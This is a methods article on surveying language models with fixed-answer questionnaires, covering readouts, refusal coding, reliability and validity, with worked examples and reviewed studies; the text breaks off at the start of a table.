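# Measuring attitudes, knowledge and traits of language models with fixed-answer surveys: validity, refusals and item response theory

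## What a fixed-answer survey of a language model measures

A fixed-answer survey of a language model is a set of questions or statements, each with a short list of permitted answers, that researchers give the model as text. They score the replies and treat the scores as a measure of, for example, the model's attitude to immigration or its knowledge of medicine. The method and most of its vocabulary come from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. An *item* is one question or statement. The *instrument* is the full set of items together with the answer options, instructions and scoring rule. The *construct* is the attitude, knowledge or trait that the instrument's designers want to measure. Researchers cannot observe a construct directly, so they have to infer it from the answers, and that inference is harder to defend for a language model than for a person.

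Researchers began trying human tests on machines in the 1960s. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, starts its history with a 1964 program by Evans that solved parts of intelligence tests. It then covers the "psychometric AI" of the early 2000s, whose proponents wanted a system that could excel on every validated test of mental ability. Large language models made it possible to give machines questionnaires about character, because they could respond to ordinary sentences. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* recounts that in 2022 Miotto and colleagues gave OpenAI's Davinci model the HEXACO-60, a personality inventory of sixty statements. Value surveys, political questionnaires and tests of risk-taking followed.

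Researchers interpret the results in two ways. One interpretation is that a model has a stable profile that a questionnaire can reveal. *AI Psychometrics* argues that models inevitably acquire some of the values, beliefs and traits that fill the human writing they are trained on, so each model may develop its own profile, which can show in its other output. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, found that the larger models' choices fitted a consistent ranking, and concluded that value systems emerge "in a meaningful sense". The other interpretation is that the questionnaire itself produces the profile. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) defend this view in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, attributing most of the differences between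 56 models to a tendency to favour one end of the scale. Ye and colleagues treat the question as open, although some of the work they review reports valid profiles for instruction-tuned models. Judging between the two interpretations requires knowing how a model's answer to an item is produced and scored.

### From an item to a number

A chat model produces its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is the prompt plus the reply so far. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. When sampling, a setting called temperature makes the distribution sharper or flatter.

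These settings can change a survey result even when the model stays the same. For example, a prompt might contain a statement and a request for a number from 1 to 5. At temperature 1, the first token of the reply might be "4" with probability 0.55, "5" with 0.25, "3" with 0.10, and "I" with 0.10, where "I" begins a sentence about having no personal opinions. Greedy decoding then returns a 4 on every call, while sampling at temperature 1 returns a 4 in about 55 calls out of 100 and a refusal in about ten. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which raises the probability of "4" to 0.79 and reduces refusals to fewer than three in 100. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the number then depends on how that reasoning happened to go.

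The remaining steps are ordinary data processing. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built a software package for them, described in *R.U.Psycho*. A template combines the questionnaire's own instructions, extra instructions for the model, the item and the answer options into one prompt. The model writes free text, several times per item. One program strips out line breaks and stray characters, a second flags apologies and refusals, and a third matches the remaining text to the closest answer option or marks it as inconclusive. The result is a row in a table, such as "item 7, call 3, answer 4". The *readout* is the method a study uses to turn the model's output into that recorded option. Text matching is one possible readout.

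Three sorts of item recur in this work. All of them use a *constrained format*, one that obliges the model to answer with one of a given set of options. An agreement item looks like this:

> Governments should require a licence before anyone trains a very powerful AI model.
> 1 = strongly disagree, 2 = disagree, 3 = neither, 4 = agree, 5 = strongly agree. Answer with one number.

A *paired forced choice* makes the model pick between two statements or outcomes. With two of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, and their wording slightly shortened, it runs:

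> Which of these states of the world would you prefer?
> Option A: You receive a pet parrot.
> Option B: AIs gain the legal right to own property.
> Respond with only "A" or "B".

A multiple-choice knowledge question has a right answer, here C:

> In which year did the European Union's AI Act enter into force?
> A: 2022. B: 2023. C: 2024. D: 2025. Answer with one letter.

Scoring differs between them. The agreement item yields its number directly, and the knowledge question yields a 1 for the right letter and a 0 for any other. A single forced choice yields almost nothing, so researchers collect many and fit a model to them. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, pooled the answers, and assumed that every outcome $o$ has a utility that fluctuates around a mean $\mu(o)$ with variance $\sigma^2(o)$. Write $d$ for the gap between the two means, $\mu(x)-\mu(y)$, and $s$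 for the combined spread, $\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}$. The model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi(d/s),$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean for $x$ is one unit higher than the mean for the other option and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ in about 84 calls out of 100. Fitting estimates the means from the observed proportions, and Mazeika and colleagues report these means as the model's utilities.

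### An invented survey

Suppose a research group wants to know whether a chat model supports AI regulation. The group writes twenty statements with the five-point scale above and puts each to the model ten times, in a fresh conversation every time, which makes 200 calls. Ten of the statements favour regulation, like the one about licences. The other ten, such as "Companies should be free to release AI models without asking any authority", are *reverse-keyed*, meaning that agreement with them indicates less support for regulation.

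Of the 200 calls, 140 give a valid answer, 70 for each keying. Another 36 are *refusals*, replies in which the model declines to answer. The remaining 24 are *parse failures*, replies in which the scoring program cannot find an allowed option, perhaps because the model wrote a balanced paragraph without giving a number. The *valid-answer rate* is therefore 70 per cent.

Before averaging, the group recodes the reverse-keyed items by subtracting each answer from 6, so that 5 always means support. A model that answered 4 to every statement would average 4 on the raw numbers but exactly 3, the neutral point, after recoding. The mean of the 140 recoded answers is 3.9, which could be read as support for AI regulation.

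### Four sources of a recorded answer

A recorded answer depends on whether the model understands the item, has a disposition or knowledge that bears on it, answers rather than refuses, and gives the answer in a form that the readout accepts.

The recorded answers don't show when a model has misunderstood a statement. Meyer and colleagues note that language models handle negation unreliably. A model that misses the "without" in the statement about companies still returns an allowed number, but that number is a response to a different statement.

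A valid answer does not prove that the model has a corresponding disposition. Personality inventories contain items such as "I like to go to parties", which presuppose a body and a social life, but a model can still answer them with a number. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to every one of 300 personality items, including items with opposite meanings. All five were open models, which the software restricted to the allowed options, so their *format compliance* (producing an answer in the requested form, whatever its content) was complete even though the content of the items had no effect on their answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review written for psychologists, cites subtler cases. In work by Sühr and colleagues, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. Oh and Demberg found that relabelling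 "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier research had reported for GPT models.

Willingness to answer depends heavily on the subject. *HealMed* (2026) asked four proprietary models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and found almost no refusals; the highest overall rate was 0.44 per cent, for GPT-4o. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate text-based environments, recorded 3,696 provider refusals, all from four Claude models and nearly all with a notice about restrictions on cyber content. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41 per cent of the items and Claude Opus 5 refused 64 per cent. They scored 44.9 and 44.2 per cent on the items they answered, but counting each refusal as a failure lowers those scores to about 26 and 16 per cent. Treating the lower scores as measures of ability would suggest a wide gap between two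 models that did about equally well when they answered. The scores on answered items are not directly comparable either, because each model answered a different selection. The notices also suggest that some refusals came from the provider's restrictions rather than from the model's own reply.

Malformed replies can leave as many answers missing as refusals do. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) presented 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, to eight models in five prompt formats. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave one in 63 per cent of calls, refused in 18 per cent and returned malformed text in 15 per cent. Hermes 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, gave a usable answer in only 37 per cent of calls but refused in barely 1 per cent. More than half of its replies were malformed, and nearly a third of them reached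 the length limit. A table that listed only missing answers would not show that Claude's and Hermes's answers were missing for different reasons.

The C recorded for the AI Act question doesn't show why the model chose it. The model may have learned the date in training, guessed with a one in four chance of being right, tended to choose the letter C or the third option, or seen this question and its answer key in training. Guessing alone raises the score. If a model has learned a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the others, it will get $k + (1-k)/4$ of all answers right on average, so a score of 60 per cent corresponds to knowledge of about 47 per cent. The 4 on the licence statement is just as ambiguous. It may reflect a lean towards regulation that also affects what the model writes for users, a tendency to agree, or a tendency to choose the digit 4.

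A single answer cannot show which of several explanations produced it, but a set of answers can if the researcher arranges the questions so that the explanations predict different answers. Reverse-keyed statements help separate an attitude from a tendency to agree, because a model that merely agrees will contradict itself. Changing the order of the options helps separate choices based on content from choices based on position. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that rel
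ates each answer to properties of both the respondent and the item, tries to separate knowledge from guessing.

### Reliability, validity and the meaning of a score

*Reliability* is the degree to which a score repeats. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe it as consistency over replications of a measurement procedure. They stress that no definition of a replication is correct for all purposes, so the investigator has to decide what may vary. In the invented survey, only the random draw of tokens varies between the ten calls for a given statement. If the ten answers agree, the group learns that sampling noise is small, but not whether the score of 3.9 would hold with a reworded instruction or twenty other statements on the same subject. Agreement at temperature zero would be even less informative, because the ten answers would be nearly identical by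 construction.

Lin separates three kinds of reliability evidence that studies often conflate. Internal consistency means that a model answers items on the same construct consistently. Test-retest reliability means that the same instrument gives similar results on separate occasions, and parallel-forms reliability means that results stay similar when prompts are reworded without changing their meaning. A study can do well on one and badly on another, so a claim that a score is reliable is incomplete unless it specifies which kind.

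*Validity* is how well evidence supports a given interpretation of a score, and high reliability does not guarantee it. Lee and Harris point out that systematic bias can lower validity without affecting reliability, and will even raise a reliability coefficient that includes the variance of the bias. The five models that repeated one number, for example, were perfectly consistent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a less extreme case. Its questionnaire used constructs derived from the behaviour of language models instead of from human traits, and it produced five stable and reliable factors. Four of them predicted neither how people perceived a model's behaviour nor objective measures of that behaviour.

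Validity applies to an interpretation of a score, because the same score can support one interpretation and not another. The group might interpret its 3.9 in three ways. The first is that the model's valid answers fall on the side of support with these statements and this prompt, which the data already come close to establishing. The second is that the model tends to favour regulation in the advice and essays it writes for users, which needs evidence from advice and essays. The third is that the model believes in regulation, which needs an account of what a belief would be in such a system. Calling the instrument valid would leave open which of these interpretations is justified.

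A survey's long record with human respondents does not carry over to language models because, in Lin's words, "changing the respondent changes what the score could mean". Lin draws on a strict view of measurement from Borsboom and colleagues, under which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score. A person who endorses "I worry about the future" has a persisting self and a stake in what happens to it, and nobody has established either for a language model. Ye and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining a construct in a language model as a systematic pattern of responses, with no claim about an inner state. This weaker definition is reasonable because it drops most of the metaphysics and keeps everything a developer needs. But the pattern still has to appear outside the questionnaire, because otherwise the construct is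 only a new name for the answers.

### Describing a model, testing its knowledge, simulating people

Researchers use fixed-answer surveys for three purposes, and a result that counts as a fault for one can be a finding for another. Some want to describe a model's default behaviour, how it behaves when it isn't told whom to imitate. Some want to measure what it knows. Others instruct the model to answer as a member of some population, such as a retired teacher in Ohio, and hope that the simulated answers match those of real people. Simulation is a separate subject, and researchers test it by comparing the answers with human data. It matters for the other two purposes because it relies on the same prompts and readouts, and because it shows how easily an instruction can shift an answer that looked like a property of the model.

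How to treat the 36 refusals in the invented survey depends on what the survey is for. In a description of default behaviour they count as data, since a model that declines a fifth of political questions in a survey may well decline them in use, and an average over the other answers hides this. In a knowledge test they would be missing data, because we can't tell from a refusal whether the model had the answer. In a simulation they would be errors if the people being imitated would have replied. The 24 parse failures are a nuisance in all three uses, although a habit of answering at length may also belong in a description of default behaviour.

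An opinion poll gains precision from many people who answer independently. All 200 calls in the invented survey go to one model, so ten answers to one statement are ten draws from one probability distribution. More calls would give a more precise estimate of that distribution but would not add a respondent. Meyer and colleagues treated each model in its default state as a single respondent and counted two sizes of the same model family as two, but they left open what a model individual is. One model is enough for a claim about that model. Methods that infer properties of the items from differences between respondents need a panel of models. Because models from one family share much of their training, such a panel contains fewer independent respondents than models.

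## Choosing the answer format and the way answers are read

The way researchers read answers can determine whether they record a reluctant model as refusing or as supporting regulation. Suppose the licence statement from the invented survey has two options, A for agree and B for disagree. At the answer position, where the model is about to produce the first token of its reply, it assigns a probability of 0.90 to a token that opens a refusal, 0.06 to A, 0.02 to B and 0.02 to everything else. Researchers who sample 100 replies at temperature 1 and read them will see about 90 refusals and six As. Other ways of reading the same model's answers give very different results.

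### Five readouts and what they do with a refusal

A first-token readout ignores the written reply and uses the probabilities themselves. The simplest version records whichever option label has the highest probability, here A. Another version keeps the proportions and renormalises, which means dividing each option's probability by the total for the allowed options:

$$P(A \mid A \text{ or } B)=\frac{0.06}{0.06+0.02}=0.75$$

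The study then reports a 75 per cent preference for A, although the model would pick A in only six calls out of 100. The 75 per cent is the share of As among the rare replies that open with an option. We can't infer from it what the model would answer if a different prompt stopped it from refusing, because that prompt could also change the ratio of As to Bs. And if a small change in wording moves 0.02 from A to B, the reported preference drops from 75 to 50 per cent, while 98 per cent of the probability stays where it was. If the study also published the total probability of the allowed options, here 0.08, readers could see that both problems might arise.

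Restricted decoding goes further and makes a refusal impossible. Before each token, software sets the probability of everything outside the allowed options to zero. In the example, greedy decoding then returns A on every call, and sampling returns it in about 75 calls out of 100. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model completes a short structured record whose answer field accepts only the listed options. The record's opening characters precede the answer, so the ratio of A to B may no longer be three to one. Another version adds a field for reasoning, where the model can write that it has no opinions but must still choose an option. The valid-answer rate is 100 per cent by construction, so it does not measure willingness to answer.

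With an instruction and a text parser, the prompt asks for a single letter, the model responds in free text, and a program searches that text for an option. The 90 refusals remain in the text, and the program can log them if it has a category for refusals. Crude matching can still count some of them as answers. For example, a program that lowercases the text and looks for the word "a" will find option A in "I am a language model".

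Retrying can also hide refusals. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) resent each item up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer. If a valid answer has probability 0.08 on each call, ten tries produce one with probability $1-0.92^{10}$, or about 57 per cent, and three-quarters of those answers will be A, the same share that renormalising gives. Rozado published the rates of invalid replies, so readers can see how much the retries concealed.

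A model can also state a probability for each option, for example 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The model writes these numbers as text, so they can differ from the probabilities it assigns to the answer tokens. A model that can write freely may refuse to give them. If software accepts only a complete set of numbers, the nearest thing to a refusal is an even split, which looks the same as ambivalence. In a survey of the model itself, 0.7 could be a forecast of its own answer, a degree of agreement, or a guess at how many people agree. In a simulation the meaning is clearer, because the model is predicting the answer of a person described in the prompt.

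The last readout lets the model answer in free text, which a person or another model then assigns to an option. It preserves the most information, because a refusal, a balanced essay and a hesitant yes remain distinguishable until they are classified. Whether a refusal stays distinct after that depends on the categories. The classifier in Ahnert and colleagues' study could return only the listed options, so it had to assign even a plain refusal to one of them.

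### The Political Compass Test, forced and unforced

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how much the format affects language models' answers to the Political Compass Test. This popular online questionnaire has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. It places respondents on an economic and a social scale. Röttger and colleagues found twelve earlier articles that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

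Röttger and colleagues first removed that pressure by giving ten models from 2023 the propositions and the options, at temperature zero, without telling them to choose. Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions gave no valid answers, and the fourth GPT version gave one. The most compliant model, Mistral 7B v0.1, gave valid answers to only 75.8 per cent of the propositions. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. The model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 of them, but only six were outright refusals, while 63 argued both sides and 22 argued one side. Most of the replies contained some kind of position, but it did not fit any of the four options.

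The next test used four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was to give only the label, and the most extreme added that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Both GPT-4 versions still gave few or no valid answers, while the GPT-3.5 versions gave valid answers at least 80.6 per cent of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when threats were added. Mistral 7B v0.1 answered every proposition under all four instructions. No single instruction therefore produced comparable response rates across the ten models. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions when the question was worded in ten slightly different ways.

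For the final comparison, the researchers dropped the answer options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for texts such as a blog post about each proposition. GPT-4 classified every text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels were at least 99 per cent accurate on a sample that people had checked. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed with them in open text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement. Of the changes that affected the economic scale, 66.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 70 per cent for Mistral went from left to right.

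All the reversals ran from agreement to disagreement, whereas one would expect some to run the other way if open text had merely released opinions that the options suppressed. A response bias probably contributed, either a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements or a tendency to argue against propositions in essays. Röttger and colleagues noted a general tendency to disagree in the open texts. The open-text prompts also applied pressure by demanding a clear stance. The experiment shows that the two formats give conflicting answers on about a third of the items, but not that the essays are closer to what the models write for ordinary users. Röttger and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test models in the setting that concerns them and to limit their claims to that setting.

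### When the first token and the text disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of conflict within a single reply. They gave six open chat models 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order. They read each reply in two ways, by taking the most probable option label at the first token and by using a trained classifier on the whole reply. The two methods disagreed in up to 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, but the rate fell to 13.3 per cent for the largest. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, since the smallest model refused about half the questions, but a considerable part had other causes. For instance, when the prompt contained a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method gave C about 85 per cent of the time for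 the largest Llama 2 model, while the written answers varied much more.

The choice of readout also changed knowledge scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0 per cent on the text readout and 34.9 per cent on the first-token readout. But in the subject "moral scenarios", the model failed completely on the text readout because it refused every question, while the first-token readout gave an answer to each one.

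A companion study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), explains part of the mismatch. Gemma 7B usually began its replies by repeating the word "Answer:", and the Llama 2 models began with a space, so the first token was not the answer. Reading a later token made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than reading the text. Gemma's first tokens and text disagreed in 56.8 per cent of cases, and its MMLU score was 30.2 per cent by first token and 50.8 per cent by text. Mistral 7B v0.2 normally began with the option letter. Its mismatch rate was only 10.2 per cent, its MMLU scores were 53.2 and 53.6 per cent, and neither method was clearly more robust. The first-token method is therefore reliable when the model puts its answer in the first token, which researchers can check on a small sample of replies.

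### Newer comparisons

All of those models are now old. Ahnert and colleagues included newer open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, and compared eight methods on 32 million simulated answers. Each prompt described a real participant in an American or German survey and asked the model to predict that person's answer. They then compared the prediction with the person's actual answer. For the reasoning models, they read the first token after the reasoning.

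First-token readouts again did badly. Ahnert and colleagues measured accuracy for individuals with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false predictions of each option. Compared with first-token readouts, restricting the model to a choice within a structured record raised the score by 0.15 on the 2016 American election and by 0.24 and 0.22 on two German elections, but the gain was close to zero on a set of American attitude questions. Classifying free text raised the score almost as much on the elections. First-token readouts scored lower partly because invalid outputs counted as errors. Stated probabilities did best overall at matching the spread of answers within groups, such as women or the residents of one state. Reasoning before the answer did not consistently improve results.

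Restricted choice and classified free text were also about equally stable. The researchers reversed the order of the options and replaced letter labels with full text, then measured agreement between the versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the largest models, agreement was 0.74 with restricted choice and 0.76 with classified free text, compared with 0.27 for first tokens.

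This success of restricted decoding does not carry over to surveys of a model's own default behaviour, where refusals count as data. Everyone in Ahnert and colleagues' data had answered the question, so ruling out refusals could only help. The poor results for first tokens generalise better, because they match what Wang and colleagues found with a different aim and older models.

When answers are read from the text of a model's reply, the difficulty moves to classifying which option the reply gives. In *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) collected replies from models including Gemini 3 Pro and had people label the option chosen in each reply. A simple rule that counts matching words misclassified 4 per cent of replies to a psychological questionnaire, 10 per cent of replies to school science questions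 and 26 per cent of replies to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They also trained four small neural classifiers. In the main comparison, the lowest error rates among them on the three sets were 10, 12 and 35 per cent.

Three of the four neural classifiers recognised none of the non-answers in the science and MMLU-Pro replies. This failure barely lowers overall accuracy when non-answers are rare, and only 3 per cent of the science replies lacked an identifiable option. In the invented survey, however, 60 of the 200 replies are refusals or parse failures. A classifier with this defect would misclassify all 60 and assign each one an opinion that the model never gave.

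Other studies report very different accuracies. Rozado used GPT-3.5 as the classifier, and one of the reported figures is for base models, which have learned only to continue text and often answer incoherently.

| Study | Method | Replies | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Word matching | Opinion questions, chat models | 55% |
| Wang and colleagues | Trained 7-billion-parameter model | Opinion questions, chat models | 99% |
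| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-4 | Open texts on political propositions | 99–100% |
| Rozado | GPT-3.5 | Political tests, chat models | 93% |
| Rozado | GPT-3.5 | Political tests, base models | 56% |
| Stroligo and colleagues | Word matching | Psychological questionnaire | 96% |
| Stroligo and colleagues | Word matching | MMLU-Pro | 74% |

Word matching was poor in one study and the best method in another, probably because the studies used different replies and compared it with different classifiers. Wang and colleagues trained a large classifier on hand-labelled replies from the models they were testing. Stroligo and colleagues trained much smaller ones, mostly on artificial replies built from templates. They also discarded replies on which their annotators disagreed, so their error rates exclude some of the hardest cases.

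Accuracy also varied between models. On the psychological questionnaire, word matching classified every reply from Gemini 3 Pro correctly, but only 81 per cent of Zephyr's. An apparent difference between two models could therefore come from the classifier's errors. Researchers can guard against this by hand-labelling a sample of each model's replies in their own survey and reporting errors on non-answers separately.

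### The case for fixed answers

A fixed format makes results comparable between models and with earlier research. For this reason, *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, an analysis from the American think tank Brookings, uses political orientation tests as an "imperfect proxy". A fixed format also takes less computation. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) collected more than 260 million answers to the Political Compass Test from seven models that played 200,000 invented characters. They judged open-ended answers computationally impractical on that scale. Ahnert and colleagues found that generating and classifying free text took orders of magnitude more processor time than restricted choice.

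*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package that supports token probabilities, restricted decoding and classified free text, so a researcher can change how answers are read without changing the rest of the survey. In one of the paper's tests, asking Llama 3.3 70B sixteen questions in a single prompt instead of in sixteen separate conversations cut the running time from about 3 hours 20 minutes to 1 hour 35 minutes. But each answer can then influence the next, which is a problem for anyone studying consistency.

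Rozado (2024) gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, and the results are the main evidence that fixed answers capture more than the quirks of one questionnaire. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of them as centrist. The tests differ in wording, scales and authorship, so their agreement makes it unlikely that one badly calibrated test produced the result. Bernardelle and colleagues cite this consistency as a reason to trust the Political Compass Test.

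The agreement among the eleven tests does not answer Röttger and colleagues' objection, because all eleven share the feature they object to. Every prompt listed the allowed answers and surrounded the item with text that urged the model to choose one. GPT-4 still gave invalid replies about a third of the time, and Rozado sent those items again. If pressure to choose moves a model's answers in one direction, it can do so in all eleven tests and make their results agree. Psychologists call this common method variance. When Rozado repeated the experiment without the closing instruction to choose, the chat models gave more invalid replies, but their scores barely changed. This makes it less likely that one forceful phrase caused the lean. But the models were still choosing from a list, and invalid replies still did not count towards the scores.

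A better answer needs methods whose errors have different causes. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, concedes that forced choices are unlike most real use and adds three measures of open text, for which models wrote policy recommendations and commentary on public figures. One measure compared the models' vocabulary with phrases that Democratic or Republican members of Congress favour. For the other two, GPT-4o mini judged the political slant of the recommendations and the sentiment towards 290 public figures. The chat models leaned left on all three, as they did on three orientation tests. Counting phrases has little in common with forcing a choice, so this agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement among eleven tests.

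One limit of Rozado's study is that a language model did the labelling for two of the measures. The methods also disagreed about base models, which scored near the centre on the tests but leaned slightly left in their open texts. Rozado notes that the Democratic phrases might simply be more common in everyday English, and warns that a different mixture of methods might rank the models differently.

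Rozado's findings are compatible with those of Röttger and colleagues. A model's average over 62 propositions can stay left of centre while 19 individual answers reverse, especially since about a third of GPT-3.5's changes on the economic scale went from right to left and offset some of the others. There is therefore better evidence for which side of centre a chat model's average falls on than for its position on any one issue or its distance from another model.

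*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Promptfoo in which every frontier model scored left of centre on 2,500 political statements, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. It repeats the criticism that such tests were designed for humans and have little in common with the tasks people give these models. Röttger and others built IssueBench, which uses realistic requests for writing help. Bernardelle and colleagues report that models tested on it show persistent biases that vary by issue.

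### Matching the readout to the question

To describe a model's default behaviour, researchers should let it write freely, use a classifier with a category for refusals, and report each category as a share of all calls. In the worked example, that means reporting about 90 per cent refusals, 6 per cent A and 2 per cent B. Researchers who are interested in the advice or essays that users receive should prompt for advice or essays, because a letter chosen from a list is weak evidence about either.

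A knowledge test should score text answers if it is meant to measure what a user can get from the model, with refusals scoring zero. If it is meant to measure what the model has learned, including what it refuses to say, it can restrict decoding to the answer options. Llama 2's refusals on moral scenarios show that the two scores can differ greatly within one subject, so a test with many refusals should report both.

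When a model simulates people who answered the question, the evidence best supports restricted choice for predicting individuals' answers and stated probabilities for predicting the spread of answers in a group.

Token probabilities remain useful for base models, which often can't follow an instruction to choose. They also suit studies of response bias, because one call gives the whole distribution that sampling would need hundreds of calls to estimate. To check whether they are reliable for a chat model, the researcher can run a pilot that compares first-token results with free replies on a sample of items. If nearly all the probability falls on the allowed options and the two methods agree, token probabilities are enough for the full survey. If the allowed options have a combined probability of only 0.08, the refusals are the main result, and the researcher should report them alongside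 the 75 per cent preference for A.

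## Classifying refusals, unreadable replies and other non-answers

A blank in a results table may mean the model declined the question, a program failed to read a clear answer, or the server never sent a reply. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by sorting the replies before scoring them. In the invented survey of support for AI regulation, 60 of the 200 calls gave no valid answer. How much the group can trust its mean of 3.9 depends on what those 60 calls returned.

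### Seven codes

Hung sorted more than 11,000 replies about AI preferences under seven headings. Applied to the statement that governments should require a licence for training very powerful models, the headings could work like this:

| Code | What comes back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | One allowed option | "4" |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | "I don't take positions on political questions." |
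| Deflection | The model turns to something else | "Licensing rules differ by country. Shall I compare some?" |
| Hedge | The model discusses the statement without choosing | "There are good arguments on both sides." |
| Malformed | An attempt at an answer that fits no option | "3 or 4" |
| Cut off | The reply reaches the length limit before an answer | Half a page of reasoning |
| Technical error | No reply from the model | A server error message |

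Some replies fit two codes. The reply "As an AI I have no political views, but if I must choose, 4" should count as valid, with a note of the disclaimer, because the model did choose. Coders therefore look for a clear choice first and consider the other codes only if they find none. A reply can also reach the length limit after it has given its answer, so Hung treats truncation as a flag that can accompany any code. A study can flag every truncated reply and use "cut off" as a code only for those without an answer.

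Coders should work without knowing which way a statement is keyed, so that their hopes for the result can't influence borderline decisions. It also helps to have two people code the same sample and to report how often they agreed, especially on hedges and refusals.

Many studies classify replies by keyword instead of having people read them. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, first checked whether a reply contained one of the options. If it did not, they counted it as a refusal when it began with a phrase such as "As an AI" or "I'm sorry,". This rule is easy to apply and repeat, but it misses refusals that are worded differently and can count a hedge as a refusal. Most of the invalid replies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed by hand disclaimed any opinion without refusing outright, and a keyword rule could easily have counted them as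 refusals.

Suppose the group in the invented survey reads its 24 parse failures and finds 13 hedges, three deflections, five replies cut off at the length limit and three malformed replies. The group can rerun the five cut-off replies with a higher limit, and a better parser may be able to read the malformed ones. No technical fix will turn the 16 hedges and deflections into answers, because the model never selected a number.

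### Retries, parsers and length limits

Retrying a call after a server error does little harm, since the model had not yet replied, but retrying after a refusal or a hedge can hide that response, as in Rozado's political tests. If the model in the invented survey had the same 70 per cent chance of giving a valid answer on every call, one retry would raise the final rate of valid answers to 91 per cent and three would raise it to 99.2 per cent. A nearly complete data set can therefore come from a model that fails to give a valid answer on 30 per cent of calls.

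In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a 68-item workplace questionnaire in the role of Lithuanian employees. When a reply lacked items or contained numbers outside the scale, their program sent the request again with the faulty reply attached and a stricter reminder. After these retries, 99.2 per cent of 22,291 calls returned a complete set of answers. This procedure suits a simulation, but the figure is weak evidence of how often the same models would decline to describe themselves.

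The parser also clipped out-of-range values to the nearest end of the scale, so it would record a 7 on a five-point scale as a 5, the strongest agreement. The questionnaire mixed five-point and seven-point scales, so a model could plausibly confuse them, and clipping would hide the mistake. A parser can also be too strict and reject valid answers. If it accepts only a bare digit, it will reject "Agree", which clearly means 4. Researchers should keep the raw text so that others can apply a different rule and see how much the results change.

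Length limits most affect models that reason before they answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) asked open models whether someone had altered their internal computation. Most models had 128 tokens for the reply. A DeepSeek reasoning model had 512, but its reasoning still overran the limit so often that 79 to 88 per cent of its replies were unreadable, depending on the condition. Ferrara excluded another model, Qwen3-14B, after only five of its 384 trials produced a usable reply. Both models would look like poor respondents in a table of valid-answer rates, although the likely cause was a setting the experimenter chose.

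Every rate also needs a stated denominator. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė logged 22,800 calls, of which 509 failed with server or rate-limit errors. Their figure of 99.2 per cent excludes these failed calls, and including them lowers it to about 97 per cent. Failed calls should be excluded when judging the models but included when judging the data collection. Technical errors may also affect some models more than others. Rate limits left Qwen3.7 Plus with only 72 to 94 of the 100 simulated employees in each main condition.

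A useful report gives the number of calls sent, the number of replies and the count for each code, by model and by item, before and after retries. In the invented survey, the refusal rate is 36 out of 200, or 18 per cent. If the group left out the 24 parse failures, the rate would be 20.5 per cent, and a reader comparing two studies could mistake the effect of different denominators for a difference between models.

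### How much the counts can vary

Hung ran every combination of outcome, model and prompt format five times. The full response counts, as percentages of each model's calls, were:

| Model | Valid | Refusal | Deflection or hedge | Malformed | Error | Reached length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
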